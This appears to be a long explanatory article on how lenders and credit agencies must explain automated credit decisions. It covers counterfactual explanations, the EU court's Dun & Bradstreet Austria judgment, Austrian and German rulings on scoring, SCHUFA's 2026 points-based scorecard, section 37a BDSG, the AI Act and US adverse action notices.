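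The second kind is a data error that changed the result, such as a repaid loan that the bank still counts. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend showing people the data held on them and letting them run the model on a limited number of alternatives. Huang and Grote agree that a counterfactual is a poor way to find such errors. In their example, a bank has recorded Aisha's debt-to-income ratio as higher than it is. She would notice the error if the bank told her what ratio would have been low enough, but it may tell her about something else, so it would be simpler to show her the record.

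The third kind of explanation, and the most useful for the man in Finland, identifies facts that the model ignored. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a bank makes the best possible use of its information, additional facts can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions and may reduce it. The model ignored the man's income and assets, which the tribunal held that the company should have considered. But a model can't process an item it was not trained on, so the applicant has to persuade a person that the new fact matters, and the outcome depends on that negotiation. The proof also assumes an ideal model, so it doesn't guarantee that a real loan officer will decide better after seeing more documents.

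All three kinds cost the bank money, because it would have to train extra models, answer people's queries without revealing the model, and have staff read what applicants send in. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a bank can't afford this, perhaps it should not automate the decision.

### How much a counterfactual can prove

Huang and Grote are less dismissive of counterfactuals, partly because they require only enough evidence to start a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn the decision. The applicant who would have got a loan by asking for 38 more has a decent case for a review, which is compatible with both papers.

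They also cover discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside because others have written so much about it. Discrimination changes the conclusion, because the counterfactual in which changing only the man's sex turned his refusal into an acceptance was evidence against the refusal itself, not just against a decision in a similar case. It did not matter whether he or the imaginary woman was more likely to repay. Even if the company was right about his risk, it broke the law by deciding his case on a forbidden ground.

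Outside such clear cases, Huang and Grote are fairly pessimistic too. One of their examples is Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. Even if a better test result would have got him an interview, to make a case for discrimination he also had to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered the result and that it did not affect his work. In another example, a model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The usual reason would be a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and tends to have too much iron. The explanation could help him contest the prediction, but only if he knows all this.

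They propose letting people ask the model several questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system, so that the company can't choose which counterfactual a person sees. The number of questions has to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. With a limit of five, a person without a case worker may ask only about income and never about language. In Finland, it took an ombudsman more than a year to get the answers, so this kind of help seems at least as necessary as the right to ask.

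### What lay people understand from counterfactuals

Another argument for counterfactuals is that they are easy to understand. The EU's highest court has since approved this kind of "what if" information. Huang and Grote point out that children learn to reason this way between the ages of about five and twelve. Experiments with adults support part of this argument.

In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne showed 127 volunteers the decisions of a simple AI system that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some participants received counterfactual explanations, some received causal ones ("because he drank..."), and some received no real explanation. All then had to predict further decisions. Those given counterfactuals predicted better than those without an explanation, but no better than those given causal explanations. The counterfactual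 group was still more satisfied with its explanations, and trusted them more, than the causal group. Participants also coped better with explanations about categories than about amounts, so loan applicants may find it harder to use an explanation that they were 400 euros short.

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for AI decisions in familiar and unfamiliar domains* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports a similar split across four experiments with 731 people. Participants found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations, but did not predict the AI's decisions any better with them. When participants made the decisions themselves, however, counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did. The preference for counterfactuals therefore has some practical basis, but it doesn't measure how well people understand the model.

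The choice of counterfactual can matter without people noticing. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, had novices play a game in which they learned from an AI's feedback. One group saw the smallest changes that would have led to a better result, and the other saw changes restricted to combinations resembling real data. The first group learned more, yet the two groups rated their experience about the same.

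These experiments tested whether people could predict a system's behaviour or make good decisions with its help, which is a reasonable test of advice. They did not test whether a person can tell from a counterfactual that a decision was unlawful. "We would have accepted you if you were a woman" needs little explaining, but lay readers would most need help with counterfactuals about a postcode or a personality test.

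## The Dun & Bradstreet judgment on what must be explained

The EU's highest court accepted "what if" information as a possible explanation in a case about a phone contract. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman, known in court as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked the agency how it had assessed her, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

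According to the Court of Justice in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret. In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", but the court found that she could not understand from this how the score had come about.

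For example, using invented numbers, suppose a score is the average of three values, and CK's are 30 for her age, 20 for her sex and 40 for her address, giving her a score of 30. If she knows only that each item counts for a third, she can't work out any of the three values or see which one pulled her score down.

The ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had already done enough, even though the agency had sent CK nothing new. She sued again. The Vienna administrative court had to specify what the agency must hand over, and in 2022 it asked the Court of Justice for guidance. The Court answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won. It had already held, in a German case, that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the business that receives the score relies heavily on it.

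### From a right of access to a right to an explanation

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court began by comparing translations of "meaningful". The Dutch version uses a word for "useful", the Romanian one a word for "relevant", and the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both useful and intelligible.

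It then reasoned from the purpose of the right, in paragraphs 53 to 58:

1. People have a right of access to their data so that they can check that the data are correct and that others process them lawfully. They need this to have data corrected or deleted, to object, and to claim compensation.
2. After an automated decision, the main purpose is to let them give their point of view and contest the decision.
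3. They can't do either properly unless they first understand the reasons for it.
4. A recital of the GDPR, part of its explanatory preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of such decisions. The Court therefore read the right of access as "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.
5. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data.

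The Court did not discuss surrogate models, but the word "actually" could make them hard to justify as explanations. A bank that sends Anna a small tree imitating its ensemble describes a procedure it did not apply to her. A court might accept a close imitation if the bank labelled it as a simplification, but it would probably not accept a tree that leads to "grant" for an applicant the bank refused.

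CK had a similar problem, since the "equal weighting" calculation apparently showed her as a good risk while the real profile showed her as a bad one. In paragraph 65 the Court held that the agency's duty includes explaining this difference. If the agency had never sent her the profile it made for the phone company, she could also demand that profile as personal data.

Under paragraph 61, the explanation must let the person understand which of their personal data the company used, however complex the system is. A truthful answer would have helped the man in Finland by telling him from the start that the lender scored him by sex and mother tongue. It would not have shown that an item such as an address was serving as a proxy, because it would have listed the address only as an address.

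In paragraph 62, the Court of Justice said the Vienna court "could" find a "what if" explanation sufficient, one that tells CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice did not require this kind of explanation or guarantee that it would always be enough. It also did not say who chooses the changes, so a company could still engage in what Huang and Grote call explanation hacking by reporting only the most innocent one.

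### What paragraph 59 means for a drawn tree

In paragraph 59, the Court held that a company can't explain an automated decision by merely sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

The Court did not rule on decision trees, so applying its judgment to a drawn tree is an inference. A full drawing describes every step the model can take. A drawing with 1,023 questions would almost certainly fail the Court's standard, and so would drawings of Rotterdam's 500 trees. The Humboldt report's remark about highly complex trees therefore now has some legal support.

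But the Court objected to length and difficulty, not to diagrams. The GDPR's preamble recommends visualisation where appropriate. Anna's tree has only four questions, so a copy with her branch marked might well be acceptable.

A court might even accept the marked branch too easily. It shows Anna the data the bank used, which seems to satisfy paragraph 61, but she could still mistake her income for the reason for the decision. The information in paragraph 62 would correct that mistake. A court that took the purpose of the right seriously could insist on both, because if Anna argues about her income, she is contesting the wrong thing. The judgment leaves that to national courts.

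### The list that the Vienna court's expert wanted

The Vienna court had appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert's minimum was far more technical than the Court of Justice's:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different people receive the same value

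If the score is a simple sum, as in the invented version of the Finnish case, almost anyone could use such a list. The man in that case could try out every change himself instead of relying on the one the company picked. If the formula consisted of 500 decision trees, he would need a programmer to do this.

The expert believed that CK could understand her profile only with the formula and the values. The Court objected to complex formulas given on their own, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. The Advocate General's advisory opinion in the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), expressly allows a company to volunteer its algorithm if it adds an explanation that people can follow.

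The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that the formula was the real one. To allow this, the agency would have to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. According to Richard de la Tour's fuller account, it would have to do so for at least 25 comparable people, without removing their identities.

Other people's scores are necessary because CK's own proves little. An agency could easily invent a formula that gives her the right score. It is much harder to invent one that also works for 25 people someone else has picked. If a false formula gives the wrong score for 10% of people, the chance that it fits 25 randomly chosen cases is

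$$0.9^{25} \approx 0.07$$

so the check would expose it about 93% of the time. A formula that is wrong for only 1% of people would pass about 78% of the time, and a small group might make up most of that 1%.

CK could hardly expect to receive the names and credit data of 25 strangers, so the Vienna court asked whether an authority or a court could do the checking for her. Richard de la Tour wanted the person to be able to verify that the method led to the result, but he thought algorithms were too complex for companies to have to disclose. He suggested anonymised examples and a description of the criteria and their weights. These would help CK understand her score but would be a weak check on an agency that chose the examples itself.

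The Court of Justice did not adopt his verification requirement. It treated the accuracy of CK's personal data as a matter for her general right to see that data, and otherwise required an explanation of what the agency actually did. CK is entitled to a true explanation but has few ways to check whether the one she receives is true.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR, because a country can't decide in advance the outcome of every conflict between two rights. A company that withholds information to protect a trade secret or other people's privacy must now give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

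Companies can therefore no longer settle the matter by declaring their scoring secret. But the person may still see very little. The Court required the handover only so that someone could weigh the interests, although the Vienna court had also asked about using it to test the explanation.

An authority that already holds the formula could test it on a sample of past scores with little extra work, and the GDPR lets authorities demand all the information they need for their tasks. Authorities are much better placed than CK to verify an explanation because they can combine the model with other people's records, as the journalists did in Rotterdam.

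Richard de la Tour expects few conflicts over trade secrets, since a company has no need to defend the secrecy of an algorithm it doesn't have to disclose. Paragraph 59 therefore also benefits companies. It spares applicants a formula they can't read, but an agency may also cite it to withhold a formula that an applicant's adviser could read.

### The dispute over whether the right exists

Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi denied it in a 2017 article. They pointed out that only the preamble, which is not binding, mentions an explanation of a particular decision. The binding articles entitle people to information about the "logic involved", but they use the same phrase for the notices that companies must give when they collect data, before any decision exists. On this reading, people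 could expect a general description of the system but not the reasons for their own result.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that the phrase should be read according to its function. They argued that information is meaningful if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision, and they saw no reason not to call the right to such information a right to an explanation.

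Richard de la Tour cites both articles and adopts a functional reading. The Court of Justice followed him, using the preamble to interpret the binding text and including the result of the decision in what a company must explain. It also noted that the right of access and the notices belong together. The argument against a right to an explanation had relied on this link, but the Court did not infer any limit from it.

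Selbst and Powles have therefore won the argument about whether the right exists. Wachter and colleagues had also warned that the GDPR's vague language could make its protections ineffective, and CK's five-year wait after a final ruling partly supports that warning. The "what if" option resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Chris Russell, though the Court does not cite their proposal.

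### How Austria has applied the judgment

The Austrian data protection authority soon used the judgment against another credit agency, KSV1870. A man had hired a service company to arrange his energy contracts, and in October 2023 the company applied online to a supplier for him. The supplier welcomed him as a customer, then refused him within the same minute because of his credit rating. He said KSV1870 had given him a risk score of 403. The supplier apparently refused anyone with a score of 400 or more.

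When he asked for an explanation, KSV1870 sent him a list of variables and told him that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) found that this explained nothing, because any variable must have one of those three effects. KSV1870 did say that missed payments are bad for a credit rating and owning property is good, but this was obvious.

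The authority gave KSV1870 four weeks to provide a proper explanation, which had to:

- disclose which specific data and which mathematical and statistical principles produce the score
- show how much each item matters and how it influences the result
- describe how the score can affect whether a contract is made, carried out or ended
- be easy to find and understandable to an average person

The requirement to show how much each item matters goes beyond the minimum in paragraph 61. It would also be the most useful to this man, who was only a few points over the limit and needed to know which item had put him there. KSV1870 had meanwhile reviewed his score by hand and improved it, after he wrote that he would sue to have any false or incomplete data corrected.

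The authority also held that KSV1870 had no right to score the man, because he had not consented and had no contract with it, and banned it from scoring him again without his consent. The authority found the supplier's automated refusal lawful. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and the authority calculated that checking each for half an hour would take about 18 full-time employees. The supplier still had to explain its decision. The privacy organisation noyb (2025), which represented the man, noted that the ruling was not final and expected the companies to appeal.

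Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has since narrowed the group of people who can demand an explanation. In December 2025 it ruled that there must have been an actual automated decision with a legal or similarly serious effect on the person, and that a score merely capable of affecting them is not enough. The court confirmed this in further rulings in 2026.

One of them, dated 11 June 2026, concerned a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. Such a company could automatically refuse payment by invoice or in instalments. The lower court had ordered an explanation because scores were generally decisive for the agency's clients. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established whether anyone had made a decision about this man or what effect any decision had on him.

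The GDPR ties the explanation to automated decisions, so the court's reading has a basis in the text. But under that reading, people must establish facts that mainly the shop and the agency know. CK could do this because the phone company had refused her openly. A customer who is simply not offered payment by invoice may never realise that a score was involved. The requirement also seems to exclude people who want to understand a bad score before they apply for a loan.

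A second ruling from the same day concerns the statistics behind a score. The trade news site PPC Land reports that a man wanted to see the statistical criteria an agency had used, which he argued were linked to his age and place of residence. The court held that such general statistics are not his personal data, even if the agency uses them to calculate his score, so he can't obtain them through the general right to see his data. The court did not decide whether the agency must disclose them as part of the logic.

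That open question matters for scores like the Finnish one, which consisted of little else. The man in that case could have received a complete copy of his own data without learning how many points he lost because of his mother tongue.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision.

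Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help where an official or a bank employee makes the final decision after seeing a score. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a case like CK's would remain under the GDPR. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system. A bank that buys its scores may know little about how they were produced, as the Austrian energy supplier showed when it referred its customer to KSV1870's information.

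European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before that date, and the rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027.

According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed requirements are those in the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that until those rules apply, there are no high-risk systems whose decisions it has to explain. A cautious applicant would rely on the GDPR for now.

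### What legal experts made of credit explanations

Legal experts have also judged whether common explanation methods meet the GDPR's requirements. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) invented a bank that uses a random forest to refuse loans. The model was trained on German credit data and was correct in 81.5% of test cases. The researchers contacted about thirty experts on data protection law and AI. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. The experts answered the questionnaire as if they were the bank's legal adviser, with an ordinary customer as the intended reader.

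Everyone saw a chart, made with the feature attribution method SHAP, of how much each item of data mattered to the model overall. Each person also saw two of three explanations of a single refusal: a SHAP chart for that customer, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for a different result.

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Could the customer contest the refusal with it? | Could the customer check that it was lawful and fair? |
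|---|---|---|---|
| Overall chart | 9 | No | No |
| Chart for one customer | 8 | Evenly split | Mostly no |
| Counterfactuals | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | Mostly no |
| Pair of rules | 4 | No or undecided | Opinions varied |

The counterfactuals did best on contesting the refusal, which fits the Court's suggestion that "what if" information may be enough. But most of the experts who saw them did not think a customer could use them to check whether the refusal was lawful, the standard the Humboldt report set. One expert thought they would be great for making a customer happy, because they show how to improve an application, but could not see how they would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

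The experts had trouble understanding the explanations. One said this was true "even" for someone "who has read a paper or two" on the subject. They generally wanted plain text alongside the charts, and one suggested giving a short answer first and more detail on request. Whether the model had been right to refuse the customer made no noticeable difference to their answers.

With so few participants, the differences between the methods could easily be due to chance. State and colleagues also collected opinions about what customers could do but did not test any customers. The experts' own difficulties are stronger evidence, since an ordinary applicant is unlikely to do better with a chart that confuses a specialist.

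Some experts also thought a justification was missing. The explanations showed which data had affected the score, but not why the bank should be allowed to rely on those data. One expert observed that most of the explanations did not contain "the lines of argumentation that you would want to make as a person".

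## The German credit score that people can calculate themselves

A company can avoid explaining a complex model by using one simple enough for people to calculate the result themselves. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, introduced such a model on 17 March 2026. SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, and banks, phone companies and landlords check its scores before signing a contract.

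Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, reports that the old score used about 250 data points, while the new one is a scorecard with only twelve criteria. SCHUFA describes the change as voluntary, though Huertas says some commentators think the EU court's rulings on credit scores had made it unavoidable.

### One person's points

Lena, an invented applicant, has never missed a payment and has no credit card. She moved into her flat eleven years ago, opened a second current account this year, and is still paying off a car loan from two years ago. Most of the points in the table come from SCHUFA's pages on the criteria. Those for credit lines, new instalment loans and remaining terms come from the consumer guide *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026).

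| Criterion | Points | Most points for | Lena | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None on record | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 20 years or more | 10 years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 15 years or more | No card | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 20 years or more | 11 years | 63 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | Over two years, or no credit line | No credit line | 36 |
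| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past 12 months | 0–117 | None | One | 82 |
| Inquiries from outside banking in the past 12 months | 0–99 | None or one | Two | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out in the past 12 months | 0–66 | None | None | 66 |
| Longest time left on an instalment loan | 0–61 | Up to three years, or no loan | Two years | 61 |
| Status of instalment loans | 0–19 | A loan repaid in full | One still open | 0 |
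| Property loan or guarantee | 0–55 | Has one | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | Done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | | **754** |

Lena is 22 points short of the top class, which starts at 776 according to Expatica. She can look up her data for free in an online account and calculate her score herself, "without any statistical expertise", as SCHUFA puts it. That claim seems fair, since she only has to add twelve whole numbers.

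SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score for minors, for people it knows too little about, or for anyone with an unpaid default. In the last case, it tells the company that there is a default instead.

### Why a scorecard is easier to follow than a tree

If $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$ and $x_i$ is what the agency has recorded about it, then

$$\text{score} = p_1(x_1) + p_2(x_2) + \dots + p_{12}(x_{12})$$

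Changing one item on the scorecard changes the total by the same amount, whatever the other eleven items are. If Lena moves house, she loses 63 points and her score drops to 691. Anyone else who leaves a flat after eleven years also loses 63 points. Anna, by contrast, had to follow other branches of her decision tree to find out whether a higher income would have helped. Like the scorecard, Amsterdam's Smart Check added up separate contributions, but it used curves, which are harder to read than whole numbers.

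The scorecard is also the model itself, not an approximation of it, so the list of points shows exactly how the score was calculated. If SCHUFA had wrongly recorded that Lena moved in last month, she could work out that the error had lowered her score by 63 points.

One event can affect several criteria, though. Suppose Lena applies for her first credit card. She loses 38 points because this is her second application of the year. She also loses the 24 points she had for not owning a card, because she gets none for a card less than six months old. The total loss is 62 points, about the same as for moving house. According to SCHUFA, she gets 23 points for the card after a year, still one fewer than for having no card. Anyone can find this in the list, but few people would guess it from the general statement that older cards are better.

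### Does a simple model predict worse?

A scorecard is easy to read because each criterion counts separately, but this can also make it less accurate. Suppose moving house is a warning sign only in people who have recently applied for several credit cards. A decision tree can check for those applications first and then count a move only against the people who made them. A scorecard deducts the same points from everyone who moved, unless its designers add a criterion for the combination.

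Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that this loss is often small or absent, and that for serious decisions people should use readable models instead of explaining complex ones. She reasoned that if an explanation matched a complex model in every case, it could replace the model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some people, and they can't tell that it is wrong about them.

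Rudin also pointed out that with data in tables, many quite different models tend to predict about equally well. When there are many such models, at least one is likely to be simple, although finding it can take a lot of work. In one of Rudin's examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offences could predict reoffending as well as COMPAS, an American system built for that purpose. In a 2018 competition on credit data from FICO, Rudin's team built a readable model that was about as accurate as complex ones. Rudin proposed that nobody should use a complex model for a serious decision if a readable one performs as well.

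Other comparisons are less favourable to simple models. In 2015 Stefan Lessmann and colleagues tested 41 methods on eight credit datasets. Random forests and some other ensembles predicted defaults better than logistic regression, a common basis for scorecards. The diabetes forest that Bastani and colleagues studied also clearly beat an ordinary tree. Lost accuracy hurts applicants as well as lenders, because a lender using a less accurate score refuses more people who would have repaid and grants more loans to people who can't afford them. Rudin's rule excludes a complex model only where a simple one does as well, so someone has to compare the two on the lender's own data.

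SCHUFA says that the new score still predicts well and that tests by its corporate customers have confirmed this. Huertas reports this claim without an error rate for either score. SCHUFA also says that 83% of people stay in the same score class, 9% move up and 8% move down. Like a surrogate's fidelity, these figures measure only agreement, in this case with the old score. They don't show whether the new score is more or less accurate than the old one for the 17% who changed class.

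### What people complained about

If those shares applied to everyone on file, more than five million people would have dropped a class. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), an analysis by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), describes complaints that advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. The centres selected especially striking cases, so the analysis can't show how common the problems are, as it states. It is still useful evidence of what people wanted to know and could not find out from the points.

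Some people could not see why their scores had fallen, since neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. One person said the old system had raised their rating just a day before the new one cut it sharply. The new scorecard can't explain such a drop, because that would require comparing it with the old formula, which was a trade secret. Lena can work out where all of her 754 points come from, but not why the old model rated her higher. When people asked SCHUFA, some got only general remarks about the method.

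Others understood the criteria and objected to them. Someone asked what their flat had to do with their finances. Several people had switched banks or phone companies to save money and resented losing points for it. A 22-year-old complained that the score treated the normal circumstances of being young as risks. SCHUFA says that people who have lived at an address for only a short time are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties, and it gives the same kind of reason for counting new accounts and cards. Jäger reports that SCHUFA answered the criticism about young people by saying that two thirds of those aged 18 to 25 are in the top two classes.

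On switching, SCHUFA replies that it counts several inquiries within 28 days as one, and that inquiries now make up about 20% of the score, down from 40% in the old score for banks. The new figure roughly matches the published points, where the two criteria for inquiries account for 216 of the 999 points, or just under 22%.

The 28-day rule helps people who compare offers, but not necessarily those who then switch. Suppose someone closes a 20-year-old current account, their only bank contract, and opens one at a cheaper bank. They lose 35 points for the new account. If the closed account no longer counts, they also lose all 69 points for the age of their oldest contract. vzbv notes that data protection rules limit how long an agency may use a contract after it ends, and that SCHUFA says it is working on a solution.

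Getting errors corrected was also difficult. One man disputed the recorded age of his address. SCHUFA would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate and sent it in, and did not tell him where it had got the data. Another man wrote in early April to ask for information and a correction, and about a month later he still had no reply. A readable model makes it easier to see how much an error lowers a score, but that is of little help if the agency doesn't respond to requests for correction.

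### How the points add up and why they are justified

In its replies, SCHUFA mostly says that people with a certain characteristic default more often. This may well be true, and it explains why a criterion helps predict defaults. But to judge whether moving house should lower her score by 63 points, Lena would need to know how much more often recent movers default, and whether the difference remains among people who are alike on the other eleven criteria. SCHUFA's page on the criterion gives no such figures. Even with them, she could object to a deduction based on how other people behave, as the Finnish tribunal did when a lender refused someone on that basis alone.

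People also can't tell from the points whether a criterion works as a proxy for age or origin. According to Jäger, SCHUFA says that neither is part of the score. But someone who moved to Germany a little over a year ago and opened a first bank account on arrival gets 12 points for that account, compared with 69 for a person whose account is 20 years old. Without a credit card, the newcomer also gets 57 points fewer than someone with a 15-year-old card. Together, these differences come to 114 points, before counting the address. Anyone can calculate this from the published list, which is an advantage over Rotterdam's 500 trees. To find out whether the gap is justified, an adviser would need the repayment records of recent immigrants.

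None of the twelve criteria concerns income or savings. In one case vzbv describes, a man with more than 300,000 euros available and no debts had a score of 695. He could presumably add up his points, but he still felt that the score had nothing to do with his ability to pay.

### Which score the lender used

SCHUFA advertises "the world's first completely transparent score" and says that individuals and companies now see the same number, but this is true only for companies that have switched to the new score. About a quarter had done so by March 2026, and SCHUFA expected half to have switched by the end of the year. Banks need their supervisor's approval before switching, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. If Lena's bank still uses an old score, her 754 points accurately explain a score that the bank did not use in its decision. Jäger reports that Christine Steffen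 of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia has criticised this uncertainty.

Even a bank that has switched may add its own criteria, such as income and regular expenses, and it decides how many points are enough. If it refuses Lena, she can't tell from the scorecard whether another 22 points would have got her the loan.

### The Bayreuth ruling

A German regional court had ordered a different kind of explanation for the old scores. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a judgment of 29 April, concerned a woman who had applied to several banks for loans of about 2,500 to 3,000 euros. They all turned her down, some without explanation. SCHUFA had sent her the data it held on her, but the court found that she could not tell from it which items had raised or lowered her scores, or by how much.

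The court ordered SCHUFA to list the data behind each score it had sent to these companies and to state, for every item, what the score would have been without it. If $S(x)$ is the actual score and $S(x_{-i})$ is the score without item $i$, the effect of the item is

$$e_i = S(x) - S(x_{-i})$$

The judges took the idea from the EU court's remark about "what if" information. They thought a formula would be useless to the woman but could interest competitors, while a list of effects would help people avoid behaviour that lowers their score.

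Removing one item at a time can make important data look irrelevant. Under the new scorecard, someone with two bank contracts that are both over 20 years old gets 69 points for the older one. Removing just one contract leaves the score unchanged, because the other still earns 69 points. Removing both would leave the person with 18 points, a loss of 51. The court anticipated this and required SCHUFA to group similar items that make no difference individually.

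But different kinds of data can also lead to the same result independently. The applicant with Anna's income and loans but only one year at the same address has two separate reasons for refusal, so leaving out any single item would not change the result. In a list of effects like the court's, it would therefore look as if nothing had mattered. The criteria of a scorecard don't have this problem, because the points for each always count.

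The court also awarded the woman 3,000 euros for the feeling of powerlessness, while accepting that she might well not have got a loan even if SCHUFA had followed the rules. It refused to ban the use of her age, sex and address, partly because SCHUFA denied using age and sex for the score. It accepted SCHUFA's explanation that the number of previous addresses matters because frequent movers miss payments or are harder for creditors to reach. The woman had not disputed this explanation, but she had no figures with which to do so.

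SCHUFA had argued that she had to prove the banks relied on its score. The judges instead presumed that companies which pay for a score use it, at least when the score is bad and the loan is small. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since made such reliance easier to prove. In *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, Pfitzer (2026) explains that a refusal soon after SCHUFA sent the score is enough. Applicants can show this much more easily than they can meet the Austrian court's requirement to establish an actual automated decision and its effects. The man in the German case had received a table in which his estimated probability of paying the same bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no reason for the difference. According to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), a court in Dresden has to hear four such cases again.

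### What section 37a requires

Since 20 November 2026, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act has set rules for scores of this kind. Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) contains the wording that parliament's legal affairs committee recommended in April. Under that wording, anyone who creates such a score has to tell the person on request, in clear and simple language:

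- which of their data and which criteria went into the score
- the relative weight of the criteria that influence the score most
- what their particular score signifies
- which scores the company has created and who received them

The company has to keep this information for a year. People can also contest a decision based on the score, give their own view and have a human decide.

SCHUFA's list of points goes further than the duty to disclose weights requires, because it covers every criterion, not just the most important ones. The duty to explain what a score signifies may be harder to meet. The Bayreuth court dismissed a similar request because it considered a probability to need no further explanation. But SCHUFA now gives scores in points, which are not probabilities. To understand what 754 points signifies, Lena would need to know how many of the people with about that score fail to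 pay.

Section 37a also bans scores that use a person's age, sex, name, address data, social media data, bank transactions, or sensitive data such as health. The ban on address data may rule out the 94 points for time at the current address. But the section doesn't define "address data", and the Bayreuth court had doubted whether the term, as used in the woman's claim, covered her number of previous addresses. The ban on using age may not stop SCHUFA from giving points for a credit card held for 15 years, which a 22-year-old is unlikely to have. A company must be able to show, using a recognised statistical method, that the data it uses is relevant, but the list of information people can request doesn't include this evidence.

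The opposition party AfD objected in committee that a score based on less data predicts less well, and that borrowers will consent to the use of more data to get better terms. Borrowers could do this because the GDPR separately allows automated decisions with a person's explicit consent.

Six days after § 37a BDSG took effect, the German data protection authorities took the position in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2026) that the section applies directly only to automated decisions. If a bank employee really makes the decision and the score is one of several factors, they say the company should still consider which kinds of data the section bans when it weighs its interests against the applicant's.

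The law that introduced section 37a also requires lenders to check a borrower's income, expenses and other financial circumstances before they grant a consumer loan. SCHUFA's points do not cover that check, so if Lena's score is good enough but her income is too low, only the bank can tell her.

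## American credit refusal notices and lists of main reasons

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and broadened in 1976, bans discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to send rejected applicants an adverse action notice, usually a short letter with a list of reasons.

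### What the letter has to contain

A lender must send its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of the regulation, publishes an official commentary on these duties. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered" and advises that more than four are unlikely to help. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes a further rule that a lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant didn't reach the qualifying score.

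The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the applicant hadn't lived at their address long enough.

CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters. One has a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "bankruptcy" and "excessive obligations in relation to income", plus a line for any other reason. A lender must give its actual reason rather than tick the nearest one. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

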